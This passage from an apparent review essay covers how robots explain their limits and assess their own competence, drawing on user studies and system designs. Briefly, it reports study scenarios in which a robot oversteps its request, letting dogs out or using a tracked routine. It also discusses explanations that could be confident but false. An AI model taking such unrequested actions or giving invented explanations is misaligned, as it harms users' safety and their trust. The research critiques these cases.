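In about a quarter of the responses to the two fuller explanations, participants said that the details helped people understand what the robot could do. One participant wrote that the explanations "helped me understand the robot's boundaries" and that they could now adjust their requests, which is what an explanation of a limit should achieve. Another planned to say just "kitchen" next time instead of naming the table, because the robot "seems capable of knowing what is best to do". That is a very broad conclusion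 to draw from one sensible choice about groceries. Lee and colleagues did not test whether either participant could predict what the robot would do next.

Trust and satisfaction were lower in three of the stories:

- **Safety:** a user asked the robot to walk the dogs. It wasn't physically able to, so it opened the back door and let them out. In 65% of cases, participants called this inappropriate.
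- **Privacy:** a user asked for a clean kitchen table, but someone else was using it. The robot cleaned the counter instead because it knew the user's routine, which 37% found inappropriate.
- **Complexity:** a user wanted flowers from the garden in the dining room vase. The robot couldn't go outside, so it took the flowers from the living room, leaving the user with another vase to fill. This was inappropriate according to 51.9%.

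In the other three stories, the figures ranged from 11% to 23.4%. Each risk appeared in only one story, so other details may have contributed. Still, participants' comments mostly criticised what the robot did after reaching its limit, not the limit itself. People have good reason to trust a robot less after it lets the dogs out. In the privacy story, the explanation lowered trust by revealing something the user needed to know, that the robot had been keeping track of their habits. One participant asked, "How did it even get to know my routine?"

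Lee and colleagues then had 24 people talk to a real robot about similar stories. Of the eight who discussed safety risks, five thought the robot should not choose an alternative by itself. For these people, "I can't walk the dogs" would have been a better response than any explanation of the open door.

### What a statement of limits can cover

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, recommend that robots tell users about their purpose, process and performance, three bases of trust that Lee and See had identified. For a robot that carries drinks to patients, the statements might be:

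| Kind of statement | What it covers | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the designers built the robot to do, and what they did not | "I can carry cups, but I can't help you stand up." |
| Process | How the robot does its tasks | "I choose my grip by what my camera software thinks the object is." |
| Performance | How well it does them | "I spill about one drink in ten." |

ROBO-GUIDE made a purpose statement about the lift buttons. The waiter's warning was mainly about performance, though it gave no figure. A performance figure is useful only if someone has measured it on the robot's actual task, because a robot that rarely spills water may spill soup much more often.

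No list of a robot's limits can be complete, because a designer cannot foresee every question people will ask. When Wachowiak and colleagues collected questions for household robots, people asked who could control the robot, whether it had found a task boring, and what it believed cleaning a room included. A patient would not listen to answers to them all. Ending a short list of abilities with "and nothing else" would help, as it would in a prompt, but the patient would still have to remember the list.

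Process statements let users work out limits that nobody listed. A patient who knows that the robot chooses its grip by what the camera sees might expect trouble with a metal cup that looks like plastic. But a tired patient may not think this through, so the designer should also have the robot state a few limits outright, starting with those that people are likely to get wrong and that could hurt them. For example, "I can't tell if you fall" matters more than the robot's inability to open jars, which the patient will discover harmlessly.

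Robots can also communicate limits without words. Pagliarani and colleagues mention movements that express incapability, such as visibly attempting something the robot can't do. At present each manufacturer invents its own signals for abilities and limits, so people have to learn new ones for every robot. Pagliarani and colleagues want manufacturers to agree on a shared set, as countries have done for traffic.

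### Whether anyone takes notice

A common objection to warnings is that people ignore them. Most of the evidence comes from studies of text-based systems, not robots. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered questions, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Much of the advice was deliberately wrong. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might "not have complete information about your context".

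On difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, this reminder helped people follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. It worked better than two more elaborate methods, highlighting uncertain words and hinting at the answer. But when people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, the reminder led them to give the advice less weight without helping them tell good advice from bad. Each person saw only two questions of each kind. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the reminder, and suggest varying it or showing it only when errors are likely.

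Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found no significant effect from making disclaimers more prominent. The 52 participants rated how much the disclaimer on each short text had influenced them, averaging 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold and 3.12 when the text had no disclaimer. Since they reported some influence even from a disclaimer that wasn't there, these ratings are weak evidence of real influence. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and that this increased their confidence in what it said. But the disclaimer was a fixed line that Todkar had attached to the text, so it reflected no awareness. A robot that recites its limits could create the same impression, and users might think it would notice limits that aren't on its list.

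Doubts about a particular answer may work better than a general warning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. When the explanation gave only arguments for an answer, people rejected a little over 40% of the wrong answers. When it also gave arguments against, they rejected just over half. Each group had only 25 people, and even with the better explanation they missed nearly half of the errors. A robot could similarly say, "This looks like your pill box, but the label is facing away from me", so that the patient knows what to check.

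Even a warning that people notice may not change what they do. Pagliarani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it as less reliable. Pagliarani and colleagues are most concerned about users who grow too trusting after many routine handovers, which a single-session study can't detect. None of the robot experiments above lasted more than one session, so they don't show whether a patient would still remember a stated limit after a month without accidents.

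### Admitting that it doesn't know why

A robot may need to state limits on its explanations ("I cannot tell why I stopped") separately from limits on its actions ("I cannot lift this"). It may be able to explain why it can't lift a tray, because an engineer recorded its load limit. It may also walk well but have no record of why it stopped in the corridor. Sanneman and Shah make a related point about a robot that recognises objects well, and correctly reports how often it does so, but explains poorly what led it to a particular answer.

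Almost all the evidence concerns the first kind of limit. ROBO-GUIDE couldn't press a button, the waiter couldn't always make out speech, and the household robots in REX always had a reason to give. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) comes closest to testing the second kind. A one-armed robot and a human partner took turns placing pieces in six puzzles, and the robot failed by design in three. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding something.

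Each of the 54 participants saw the robot react to failures in three ways. After one failure, it said nothing. After another, it said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised, and asked the person to make any fixes needed. After a third, it named the fault (for example, "I didn't fully close my gripper"), apologised, and corrected the mistake if the piece was missing or misplaced.

For misplaced and dropped pieces, people trusted the robot more after either statement than after silence. The vague admission did not score significantly lower than the full explanation, even though the robot also fixed the problem when it explained fully. When the robot stayed silent, people were unsure what to do, and some were annoyed or found the robot less reliable. Participants were divided on the vague admission. It made one more sympathetic and willing to help, while another was troubled that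 the robot couldn't fix the problem by itself.

Neither statement made a significant difference when the robot froze. Tabatabaei and colleagues suspect that calling a brief pause a failure can even reduce trust, since many people took the pause for ordinary processing time. This is only a suspicion, but it is the best support in these studies for the worry that such admissions make people trust a robot less than it deserves.

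The experiment is encouraging for robots that lack an explanation, but it doesn't settle whether they should admit it. The vague statement combined an admission with an apology and a request for help, and any of these could have raised trust. It also left open whether anything had gone wrong, which is different from saying that the cause is unknown. Most importantly, no version of the robot gave a confident but false explanation, as a language model without the relevant data may do. Hong and Roth's participants grew more confident after reading explanations that hardly helped them, so a false explanation might well get better ratings than an honest "I don't know". A fair comparison would also need to measure what people did next, such as whether they checked the gripper or dried a cup that was already dry.

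A robot would also have to recognise when it doesn't know. Pathak and Krishna gave six fairly small open models camera images of a robot's failure and a list of possible causes that included "cannot be determined". That is a reasonable answer for dropped objects, because the images reveal little about why an object slips. But whether Qwen2.5-VL chose it depended on its place in the list. The model chose it for every dropped object when it came last, but at most 6% of the time when it came first, when the model picked the second option in 33 of 35 cases. Two related models kept choosing "cannot be determined" for dropped objects wherever it appeared, but one of them also chose it for most failures whose cause the images did show.

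An "I don't know" from a language model can therefore be as unfounded as an invented reason. Pathak and Krishna recommend that engineers base the decision to ask a person for help on how accurate the robot's diagnoses have been, not on the model's stated confidence. The same approach would work for admissions of ignorance. If no force readings reach the model, ordinary software could have the robot say "I have no information about why the cup slipped", regardless of the model's output. The robot could then ask the patient what happened. The two models whose questions Pathak and Krishna examined most closely never asked such an open question, even after saying that the cause couldn't be determined. They asked about particular causes, usually ones they had already treated as likely.

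## Teaching users how a robot works and where it fails

Researchers have also tried to teach people how a robot works so that they can predict its limits. They have used videos, live displays and hands-on activities, and some have had a robot show through its movements what it can't do.

### A robot that learned the names of objects

In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) taught people about Johnny, a robot that learned the names of objects. The user greeted it, said "Learn an object!", held a cup in front of its camera and said "This is a cup." The robot then stored the name.

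The robot couldn't recognise cups, though this looks like teaching a small child. Each object had a printed marker, similar to a QR code, and the robot stored the object's name with the marker's number. If someone had moved the cup's marker to a shoe, the robot would have called the shoe a cup.

The researchers chose three technical concepts to teach, and filmed a person making a mistake related to each one.

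| Concept | How the robot worked | The person's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Marker recognition | It identified objects only by their markers | Turned the marker away from the camera |
| Speech parsing | It matched the words it recognised to fixed sentence patterns | Said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup" |
| State machine | It went through a fixed sequence of steps, each needing a particular input | Named the object before showing it |

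After each mistake, the robot said only that something had gone wrong.

An instruction video explained the concepts using a 3D model of the robot and short texts read aloud. The texts avoided comparing the robot to a person. For example, they described the microphone as processing speech, not as letting the robot hear. During the conversation, a live display showed what the robot was doing. It drew boxes around the markers in the camera image and showed the recognised words as chat messages, in green if the robot could interpret them and in red if it couldn't. An icon showed the current step.

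The study compared 122 online participants in the United States. Of these, 31 got both the video and the display, 38 only the video, 29 only the display, and 24 neither. Everyone watched one successful conversation with the robot and then the three failed ones. They wrote down why each had failed, and the researchers marked the answers right or wrong.

People who got both the video and the display gave significantly more correct explanations than each of the other groups. Neither the video nor the display alone was significantly better than nothing. People might need both to understand cases like "It is a cup" in a red bubble, where the robot got the words right but rejected the sentence. Those who have seen only the display may not know what the red means, while those who have seen only the video know that the robot accepts a limited range of sentences but get no sign that it has just rejected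 one.

People explained the marker mistake much more often than the other two, probably because they already knew that a QR code has to face the camera. Only about a third could explain the mistake in the sequence of steps. Those who explained the speech and sequence mistakes often said they had noticed how the conversation differed from the successful one, so seeing the robot work properly also helped.

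Participants who explained all three mistakes rated the robot as less humanlike but easier to use than those who explained none, so understanding its limits evidently didn't put them off. However, they had only watched someone else use the robot, and the mistakes closely matched the concepts in the video. The study doesn't show whether they could have predicted a limit that nobody had taught them, or avoided the mistakes themselves.

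### When people had to use the robot themselves

*Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021) reports a later online study in which 81 people had 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot three areas of a flat, such as the kitchen. For each area, they moved a figure into the robot's sight, typed a command to make the robot follow, led it to the right place, and typed another command to say they had arrived.

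Few people had understood the state machine, so the researchers gave this robot a control program designed to be easier to understand. The program consisted of behaviours that could each run only under certain conditions. For example, the robot might start following someone only if it detected a person and had received the right command.

Everyone watched a video of about eight and a half minutes explaining the program. About half then followed a tutorial in which they built the behaviours themselves by filling in forms, while the rest watched a video on how to do the task. About half of each group also had a live display of what the robot detected and which behaviour it was running. After working with the robot, everyone took a multiple-choice test with three options per question.

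People who had built the behaviours scored higher on the test. On questions about behaviours, those who did the tutorial without the live display got 70% right, compared with 35% for those who had neither the tutorial nor the display. The group with neither got 39% right overall, when guessing would give 33%, so the video by itself seems to have taught them little that they could recall.

Building the behaviours didn't make people better at the task. In each of the two groups that did the tutorial, 60% taught the robot all three areas, compared with 65% of people with neither aid and 81% with only the live display. With about 20 people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The tutorial also hindered some people, who took too long over the forms or never finished them. The tutorial groups included 14 of the 18 people who didn't teach the robot a single area.

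The figures look different for people who taught at least one area. Of these, 24 of the 26 who had done the tutorial went on to teach all three, compared with 30 of the 37 who had not. The tutorial may have helped those who completed it, or it may only have screened out people who would have struggled later.

Hindemith and colleagues found that people who completed the task scored higher on the test, and concluded that knowing how the robot works improves the interaction. But participants took the test after the task. Those who got the robot to work had seen its behaviours run from start to finish, so their success may have increased their knowledge instead of the other way round.

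The live display did not raise test scores, but it may have helped people while they used the robot. Among those who completed the task, people with the display moved out of the robot's sight 6.7 times on average, compared with 9.2 for people without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

Some of those who failed had treated the robot like a chatbot that always answers, and many participants didn't open the list of commands it could interpret. The researchers partly blame their own interface, which looked like a messaging app. Others who failed got the robot to follow them to the right place but never told it that they had arrived. A person might have realized this when the participants stopped walking, but the robot needed the command.

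### Causing the failures on purpose

In *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems*, Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues had people make robot technology fail. They hope such lessons will eventually help lawyers and policymakers, who may have to write rules for robots without technical training.

In one activity, a small 3D-printed robot stands in a model hospital on a table. The participant looks at it through a tablet, which adds red lines for the robot's laser beams and a bar graph of the distances they measure. The experimenter moves the robot along a corridor and past a corner, and the participant watches the bars change. Once the participant understands the graph, the red lines disappear. The experimenter then puts the robot in two different places that produce the same graph, such as two similar corridors. The participant can see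 that the places are different, but also that the robot can't tell them apart from its laser readings.

In another activity, the lasers miss the thin legs of a table. A separate lesson on object detection uses a camera and a program that draws a box around a wet-floor sign. Participants try to make the box disappear by moving the camera too close, tilting it, changing the light, or hiding the sign behind other objects.

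Participants took a picture-based test before and after the lesson. They had to predict where the robot would fail, choose the reason and pick a way to fix it. Some did the activities in person, while others used a website with videos instead.

The navigation lesson improved people's answers, and worked better in person than on the website. The object detection lesson had less to add because people did well on those questions from the start. *Crafting Quality Law and Policy for Robotics* (Grimm, Smart and colleagues, 2023) attributes the high starting scores to everyday apps that use computer vision. People may know from their phones, for instance, that face recognition can fail in the dark. Object detection scores fell in the website group, perhaps because people were tired or bored.

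The in-person group also had an experimenter in the room, which may have made them pay more attention. Every group got some form of the lesson, so practice with the questions could explain part of the improvement. The pictures may also have made the test easier. Someone who sees a dark photograph can guess that darkness is the problem, but may not think of it when sending a robot down an unlit corridor.

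Both this study and the one with Johnny suggest that people need less teaching about cameras than about robot parts they have never encountered in daily life. A short lesson for nurses could therefore skip the fact that a camera can't see through a curtain and spend the time on how the robot works out where it is.

### Teaching what an explanation means

People may also need to learn how to use a robot's explanations. In Gebellí and colleagues' study, for example, a ward robot reported a closed door when it found no path into a room.

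In *How to help humans understand robots*, Zewe (2022) reports that researchers at MIT and Harvard recommend teaching users what a type of explanation means, when to use it and where it doesn't apply. The advice draws on *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, in which Booth, Sharma and colleagues review 35 papers, mostly about people teaching robots.

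One theory they use, the variation theory of learning, holds that people grasp a concept by seeing what changes and what stays the same. It recommends four steps in a fixed order. The table shows an invented lesson that applies these steps to the ward robot.

| Step | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | A trolley blocks the same open doorway twice, and the robot reports a closed door both times |
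| Contrast | Only the feature that matters | The trolley moves aside to leave a path, and the robot reports nothing |
| Generalisation | Everything except that feature | A wheelchair, a bed and a closed door each block a different room, and the robot gives the same explanation |
| Fusion | Everything | Staff follow the robot on its normal round and predict its alerts |

The lesson would also need an example where the explanation doesn't apply, such as an alert about someone lying on the floor, because staff on the real ward grew more confident even about things they had no chance to learn.

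In *How to Understand Your Robot*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues argue that studies rarely show people enough of a robot's mistakes. They warn that people who see a robot only succeed, or only fail, get a biased idea of how competent it is. Sales demonstrations usually have this problem, since the seller doesn't want the robot to fail in front of a customer.

None of the 35 papers followed all four steps in order, so the review can't show that the sequence works for robots. The evidence for the sequence comes mainly from teaching other subjects, such as mathematics and chemistry. Booth and colleagues accept that people can often learn without the strict order. The videos of Johnny provide a little indirect support for contrast. Each failed conversation contained one mistake, and people found some of the mistakes by comparing the failed conversations with the successful one.

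### Showing a limit through movement

When a robot fails, it can also show what it can't do, without a lesson beforehand. If it grips a cup that is too heavy to lift and then just stops, an observer may not know what it was doing or what went wrong. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a method in which the robot keeps its gripper on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining to lift it.

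The program starts from the direction in which the gripper would have moved if the task had worked, which in this case is straight up. It then looks for a movement in which other parts of the robot, such as the elbow and shoulder, go in that direction. Each part gets a score:

> score = distance the part moves × distance the gripper should have moved × (cos θ)ᵏ

Here θ is the angle between the two directions, and k sets how much a wrong direction counts against a movement. The researchers used k = 3 for the movements they showed to people. Suppose the gripper should have risen 20 cm. If the elbow moves 10 cm straight up, cos θ is 1 and the score is 200. If it moves 14 cm at an angle of 45 degrees, the score is only about 99, even though it moves further. With k = 1, the two movements would score almost the same.

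The program adds up the scores and subtracts a penalty for jerky movement. It rules out any movement that would shift the gripper or hit something. The robot makes the resulting movement quickly, returns more slowly, and repeats this twice. Finding the movement takes about half a second if the robot's base stays still and a few seconds if it can move.

When the researchers had the program simply imitate the arm's final position in a successful lift, the elbow went down, which didn't look like lifting.

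In the main study, 120 people watched online videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements. The others saw the robot repeatedly back away from the object and return to it, an approach from earlier research. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% identified the robot's goal from four options, compared with 60% of the others.

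People also got better at identifying why the robot had failed. They ranked five possible causes, and the correct one rose from an average position of 3.02 to 1.98. The researchers also considered "The robot was not strong enough" a reasonable answer, because raising an elbow can't show whether the cup is too heavy or the arm too weak. The wrong options included a software crash and waiting for permission.

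Kwon and colleagues hoped that such movements would help people judge what the robot could do in other tasks, but they didn't test this. The movements may also mislead people. Raising the elbow does nothing to lift the cup, and the program chooses the movement after the robot has detected that it can't continue. Participants rated the robot as more trustworthy and more like an animated character when it moved this way. A patient who sees this movement might conclude that the robot is making an effort and could lift the cup if it tried harder.

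The method works only when the robot is holding or touching an object and can't move it as planned. It can't show that the robot failed to grasp a cup or didn't detect one. Ngo (2024) compared ways of explaining a wider range of failures in person, including failed grasps and failures of perception. The robot used head movements alone or combined them with arm movements, projected images or speech, and people preferred speech to the non-verbal explanations. This preference doesn't show which method people understood best, but a failure to see a cup is hard to convey with arm movements.

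### Time, kinds of limits and software updates

The table compares the four methods. None of the studies tested what happens after a software update, so the last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Time it takes users | Limits it conveys | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical video with a live display | Several minutes, then some attention while using the robot | How the robot processes what it detects and what input it needs | The video may be out of date, but the display can show the new behaviour if developers maintain it |
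| Causing failures by hand | About 20 minutes per topic, not counting the tests before and after | Situations in which sensing or navigation fails | Limits of the sensors remain, but limits of the software may change |
| Varied examples of an explanation | Unknown, because nobody has tested the full sequence | What the explanation covers and where it stops applying | The lesson holds until the robot produces its explanations differently |
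| Movement that shows a limit | Seconds, each time the robot fails | A movement that the robot can't complete | Users have nothing to relearn |

A nurse who will work with a robot for years could reasonably spend 20 minutes learning how it gets lost. A patient in hospital for two days probably couldn't, and would be better served if the robot moved or spoke to warn them when a problem came up. But the robot makes the warning movement only after it has reached its limit. This is soon enough when the robot can't lift a cup off the table, but a patient who expected it to notice a fall needed to know earlier.

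Lessons about hardware should last longest, while a software update can quickly make lessons about software out of date. After an update, a robot will still miss objects below the height of its laser unless another sensor can detect them. But if Johnny's developers replaced its fixed sentence patterns with a language model, "It is a cup" would probably work, though users who kept saying "This is a cup" would be no worse off.

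An update can also make an old lesson dangerous. Suppose nurses have learned that the ward robot reports blocked doorways as closed doors, and use these alerts to find trolleys that need moving. If an update makes the robot check the door itself with a camera, it may stop reporting the trolleys, and nurses who get no alert would assume the doorway is clear. The developer would need to tell them that the robot may no longer report trolleys, since a notice that door detection has improved would probably make them rely on it more.

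## Robots that explain from their own records and estimate their own competence

A software update can make a lesson about a robot out of date, but explanations drawn from the robot's current rules and records would change with the software. Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University has built a system that explains itself this way, and another that estimates how likely a robot is to succeed at a task.

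### Causes, purposes and norms

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that a social robot's explanations must accurately describe how it came to act, because people nearby will rely on them when deciding what to do. In one of their examples, a robot with a low battery stays still because a child is blocking its charging station. A full explanation would give the cause (the robot detected a child in its path), the purpose (it was trying to recharge) and the norm (it must not risk hitting anyone). Without the norm, an onlooker would see only that the robot had failed to recharge.

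The norm also has to be part of the program that controls the robot. If a robot says "I'm just trying to help" but nothing in its program represents helping, the sentence has no necessary connection to what the robot does. Arnold and colleagues call such explanations "crass and manipulative".

Arnold and colleagues also describe a real robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out nearby, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police. The buttons didn't do that, and the robot continued its patrol. They suggest that such a robot could state its role and tasks, even before anyone asks. If it had said "I only patrol for litter and can't call the police," the bystander would have looked for a phone. A full account of its programming would have been just as accurate but useless in the middle of a fight.

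### How a shopping robot answers "why?"

Arnold and colleagues added their explanation system to DIARC, the group's robot control software. Their running example is a robot in an imaginary shop that sells a watch and a pair of glasses. The robot can afford either item but not both, and it has two rules:

1. Never leave the shop holding an item you haven't bought.
2. Leave the shop holding every item.

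The researchers write the rules in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each rule has a priority, and the rule against stealing has the higher one, so no number of extra items can make up for one theft. If two rules have the same priority, the program multiplies the number of violations of each by a weight and selects the lower result. The table applies the rules to four possible plans.

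| Plan | Items stolen | Items left behind | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 | Joint first |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 | Joint first |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 | Third |
| Buy the watch and take both | 1 | 0 | Fourth |

The program chooses arbitrarily between equally good plans, and in the example the robot buys the glasses. When a user asks which rules it broke, the robot reports that it left without the watch. The user asks why it didn't leave with everything, and it replies that it could have, but "that would have broken more important rules". When the user asks how it would have done so, it describes picking up both items, buying only the watch and leaving. When the user asks why that would have been worse, it says taking unbought glasses is worse than leaving the watch behind.

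To answer a "why" question, the program goes through up to three steps:

1. It checks whether the thing the user asks about is true. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the program answers that it did.
2. It checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. If the user asks why it didn't buy everything, the program answers that this was impossible.
3. If the robot could have done otherwise, the program finds the best plan in which it does, and compares the rules broken by that plan with the rules the robot actually broke.

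The program works out the alternative only after the user asks, but evaluates it by the same rules and priorities that determined the robot's action, so the answer is not a rationalisation. Users can also test the rules by asking what the robot would have done under different ones. When a user tells the robot to suppose that it didn't have to leave with everything, the robot says it would simply have left the shop.

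The explanations still end quickly. At the second step, the program can report that buying both items was impossible but not that the robot had too little money, so an owner who would gladly have provided more doesn't learn that money was the problem. If someone asked why the robot chose the glasses over the watch, the program could truthfully show only that the watch would have been no better, whereas a person might invent a preference.

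The system also assumes that the robot has complete information about its surroundings and that every action has the expected result, which rules out accidents such as a cup slipping. Arnold and colleagues point out that an explicit plan helps to distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one, or from one based on a misheard instruction. But the plan can't show why the accident happened. To explain the accident, the robot needs records of what its body did and estimates of how often its actions fail.

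### When a network has no rules to read

Many newer robots choose their movements with a learned network, which contains no list of rules that an explanation could cite. Arnold and colleagues accept that some robots may therefore be unsuitable for highly social settings unless a person is there to explain what they can and can't do. That would rule out many current robots, and other researchers have looked for ways to explain what these robots do.

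One way to explain a robot's behaviour is to keep explicit records of what happens around its learned network. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes systems that give a language model the robot's logs, its model of the task or its behaviour tree, which is a branching plan of actions and checks. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* describes others that automatically detect important events and store the robot's internal state and details of its surroundings. Suppose a behaviour tree triggers a learned network to grasp a cup, then checks whether the cup is in the gripper. The record can show that the grasp failed, but not why the network put the gripper in the wrong place.

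A language model may also add reasons that aren't in the record. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) instead derives its answers from the structure of the robot's behaviour tree and information about how the robot's situation changes. It also cites a user study in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than those from fixed templates.

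Another approach is to estimate whether the network's movements will work. Robots often learn by imitating demonstrations, and *CalVLA* (2026) points out that this doesn't teach them whether their own attempts will succeed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) compared such models' confidence with their actual success and found that the two didn't match well. The paper proposes two fairly simple corrections. One combines the model's confidence across several wordings of the same instruction, and the other adjusts confidence separately for different parts of a movement.

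*VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance of success from the network's internal activity without changing the network, and has been tested on real robots. *CalVLA* (2026) retrains the network to be more confident during successful attempts than during failed attempts at the same task. Either could give a robot grounds to say "I'll probably drop this", but not to explain why.

### Predicting success before, during and after a task

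Robots with explicit plans can estimate their success more simply by keeping count. Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Can You Do This?*, using DIARC on a small humanoid Nao robot that had a dance of seven movements. Before the dance, the robot listed the movements and gave its probability of success as 0.9. When the instructor paused it partway through, it named the current, previous and next movements. After finishing, it gave the probability as 0.91667.

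The first figure came from the researchers, who had entered it in advance. The second fits a running average in which the 0.9 counts as five earlier attempts and the new dance as a sixth:

> (0.9 × 5 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.91667

The five decimal places make this sound far more precise than it is. An answer such as "about nine times in ten, but I've only danced once" would give a user a better idea of the evidence.

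The program estimates the chance of success at a new task by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If the robot has never tried a basic movement, the program assumes a rate of 0.5. A new dance of seven untried movements would get 0.5⁷, or less than 1%, even if every movement were as easy as lowering an arm. A user would take this to mean that the dance is very difficult, so it would be better for the robot to say that it has never tried the movements.

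Frasca and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the demonstration. The robot's estimate during a task still covered all the steps, including those it had finished. It also ignored the surroundings, although picking up an object is much harder on a cluttered table than on an empty one. The researchers suggest having the robot simulate a task before estimating, which would require good models of the objects involved.

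Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, deal with the surroundings in a different way. Their program is for a robot that looks for people using learned vision. It compares the current camera image with images of places the robot has been before, and calculates how familiar the place is:

> familiarity = exp(−d² ÷ S²)

Here d is the difference between the current image and the most similar earlier one, and S controls how quickly familiarity falls as the difference grows. The researchers used a large collection of photographs to set S so that a photograph and its closest match typically scored 0.5. At twice that difference, the score would be about 0.06.

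In an unfamiliar place, the robot asks a person whether it is doing well. In a test on recorded images from an office building, the person said it was competent in a corridor, and the program applied this answer to other corridors. The person said it was not competent in a laboratory, where desks and chairs partly hid people and some people were sitting. On a second trip, the robot could assess itself in both places without asking.

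The robot got all its information about its competence from that person, and the program applied it to places that looked similar. A hospital corridor full of people in wheelchairs might look familiar enough for the program to wrongly predict that the robot would do well there. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, add a second check for errors of this kind. It estimates whether the robot's prediction is right, using information such as how closely the situation resembles the training examples and how much of the task the robot has completed.

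Scheutz's group has not yet built a system that can answer everything a user might want to ask. The later shopping system can discuss what the robot would do under different rules, but it gives no probability of success because it assumes that actions always work. The dancing robot gives a probability but can't explain a failure. Norton, Gautam and colleagues (2022), including Scheutz, propose separate measures for how well a robot assesses its own proficiency, how well it communicates this, and how well people understand it. A robot could do well on the first two measures even if its user misjudges its proficiency.

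### A faulty camera and a confidence figure

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested how people use a robot's confidence. Participants worked online with a simulated robot on three missions, searching eight buildings in each. The robot entered every building first and called it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation and had to restart the mission.

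The high-ability robot was always right, while the low-ability robot had a faulty camera, so it sometimes missed gunmen and called a dangerous building safe. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict. Others also heard its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or a report of what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. The table shows the results for the 140 people in the analysis.

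| Robot | Explanation | Correct decisions | Successful missions | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | None | 71.9% | 52.2% | 4.31 | 3.66 |
| Low ability | Confidence | 91.9% | 97.1% | 6.15 | 5.51 |
| Low ability | Sensor report | 87.0% | 93.7% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| High ability | None | 93.4% | 77.4% | 6.39 | 5.82 |
| High ability | Confidence | 87.8% | 94.7% | 6.18 | 5.53 |
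| High ability | Sensor report | 93.0% | 91.7% | 6.57 | 6.27 |

Both kinds of explanation greatly improved decisions with the low-ability robot. That robot was wrong about one time in six, so a person who always followed its advice would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only its verdicts did worse than that, perhaps because its mistakes led them to ignore good advice too. People who also heard explanations did better than 83%. The explanations made no significant difference with the high-ability robot.

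The confidence figures helped because they were lower when the robot was more likely to be wrong. If the camera detected no gunmen but the microphone picked up hostile talk, the program's confidence fell when it combined the two readings. A learned network whose confidence stays high when it fails would give people no such warning and could make their decisions worse.

People's ratings of the robot were much less accurate than their decisions. When the robot gave confidence figures, they trusted the one with the broken camera almost as much as the one that was always right. They also felt that they understood how it made decisions, although a percentage doesn't explain that. Wang and colleagues call this concerning, and note that confidence figures wouldn't help anyone find the broken camera. Sensor reports could, because a user might notice that the camera kept missing gunmen. The study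 didn't test whether anyone worked this out.

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, give another reason to be wary of ratings. They analysed a version of this experiment and a later one, in which the robot's readings and advice followed a fixed script. People who had made better choices tended to rate the same robot more favourably, for example as more concerned about their welfare. Participants who ignored good advice and died in the simulation may have blamed the robot.

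The robot in the later experiment learned from its mistakes which sensor readings to rely on. It turned what it had learned into a decision tree, and explained its advice by giving the path through the tree that led to it. One group also heard what the robot had learned from each result, and made more correct decisions than people who heard only the reasons for its advice or no explanation. The tree is another answer to the objection about learned systems, at least for simple ones. A small tree can cover the combinations of readings from three sensors, but not everything a network might detect in a camera image.

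### Saying everything or only what is certain

A robot often has several possible explanations and can't tell which is right. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) describe a trade-off between completeness (giving all the information, even when some of it is uncertain) and soundness (giving only statements with very high confidence). They built a chat system for people who supervise underwater vehicles, often over poor communication links. When an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upwards, the system may give two reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle is coming up for a satellite position fix, or it is moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again after more data has arrived, the system gives only the position fix, with high confidence.

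A sound answer to the first question would have been "I don't know yet". That avoids a mistake but leaves out that both likely reasons are harmless, which may be all the operator wants to know. A complete answer can also cause trouble if a busy operator has to read through a list of unlikely reasons.

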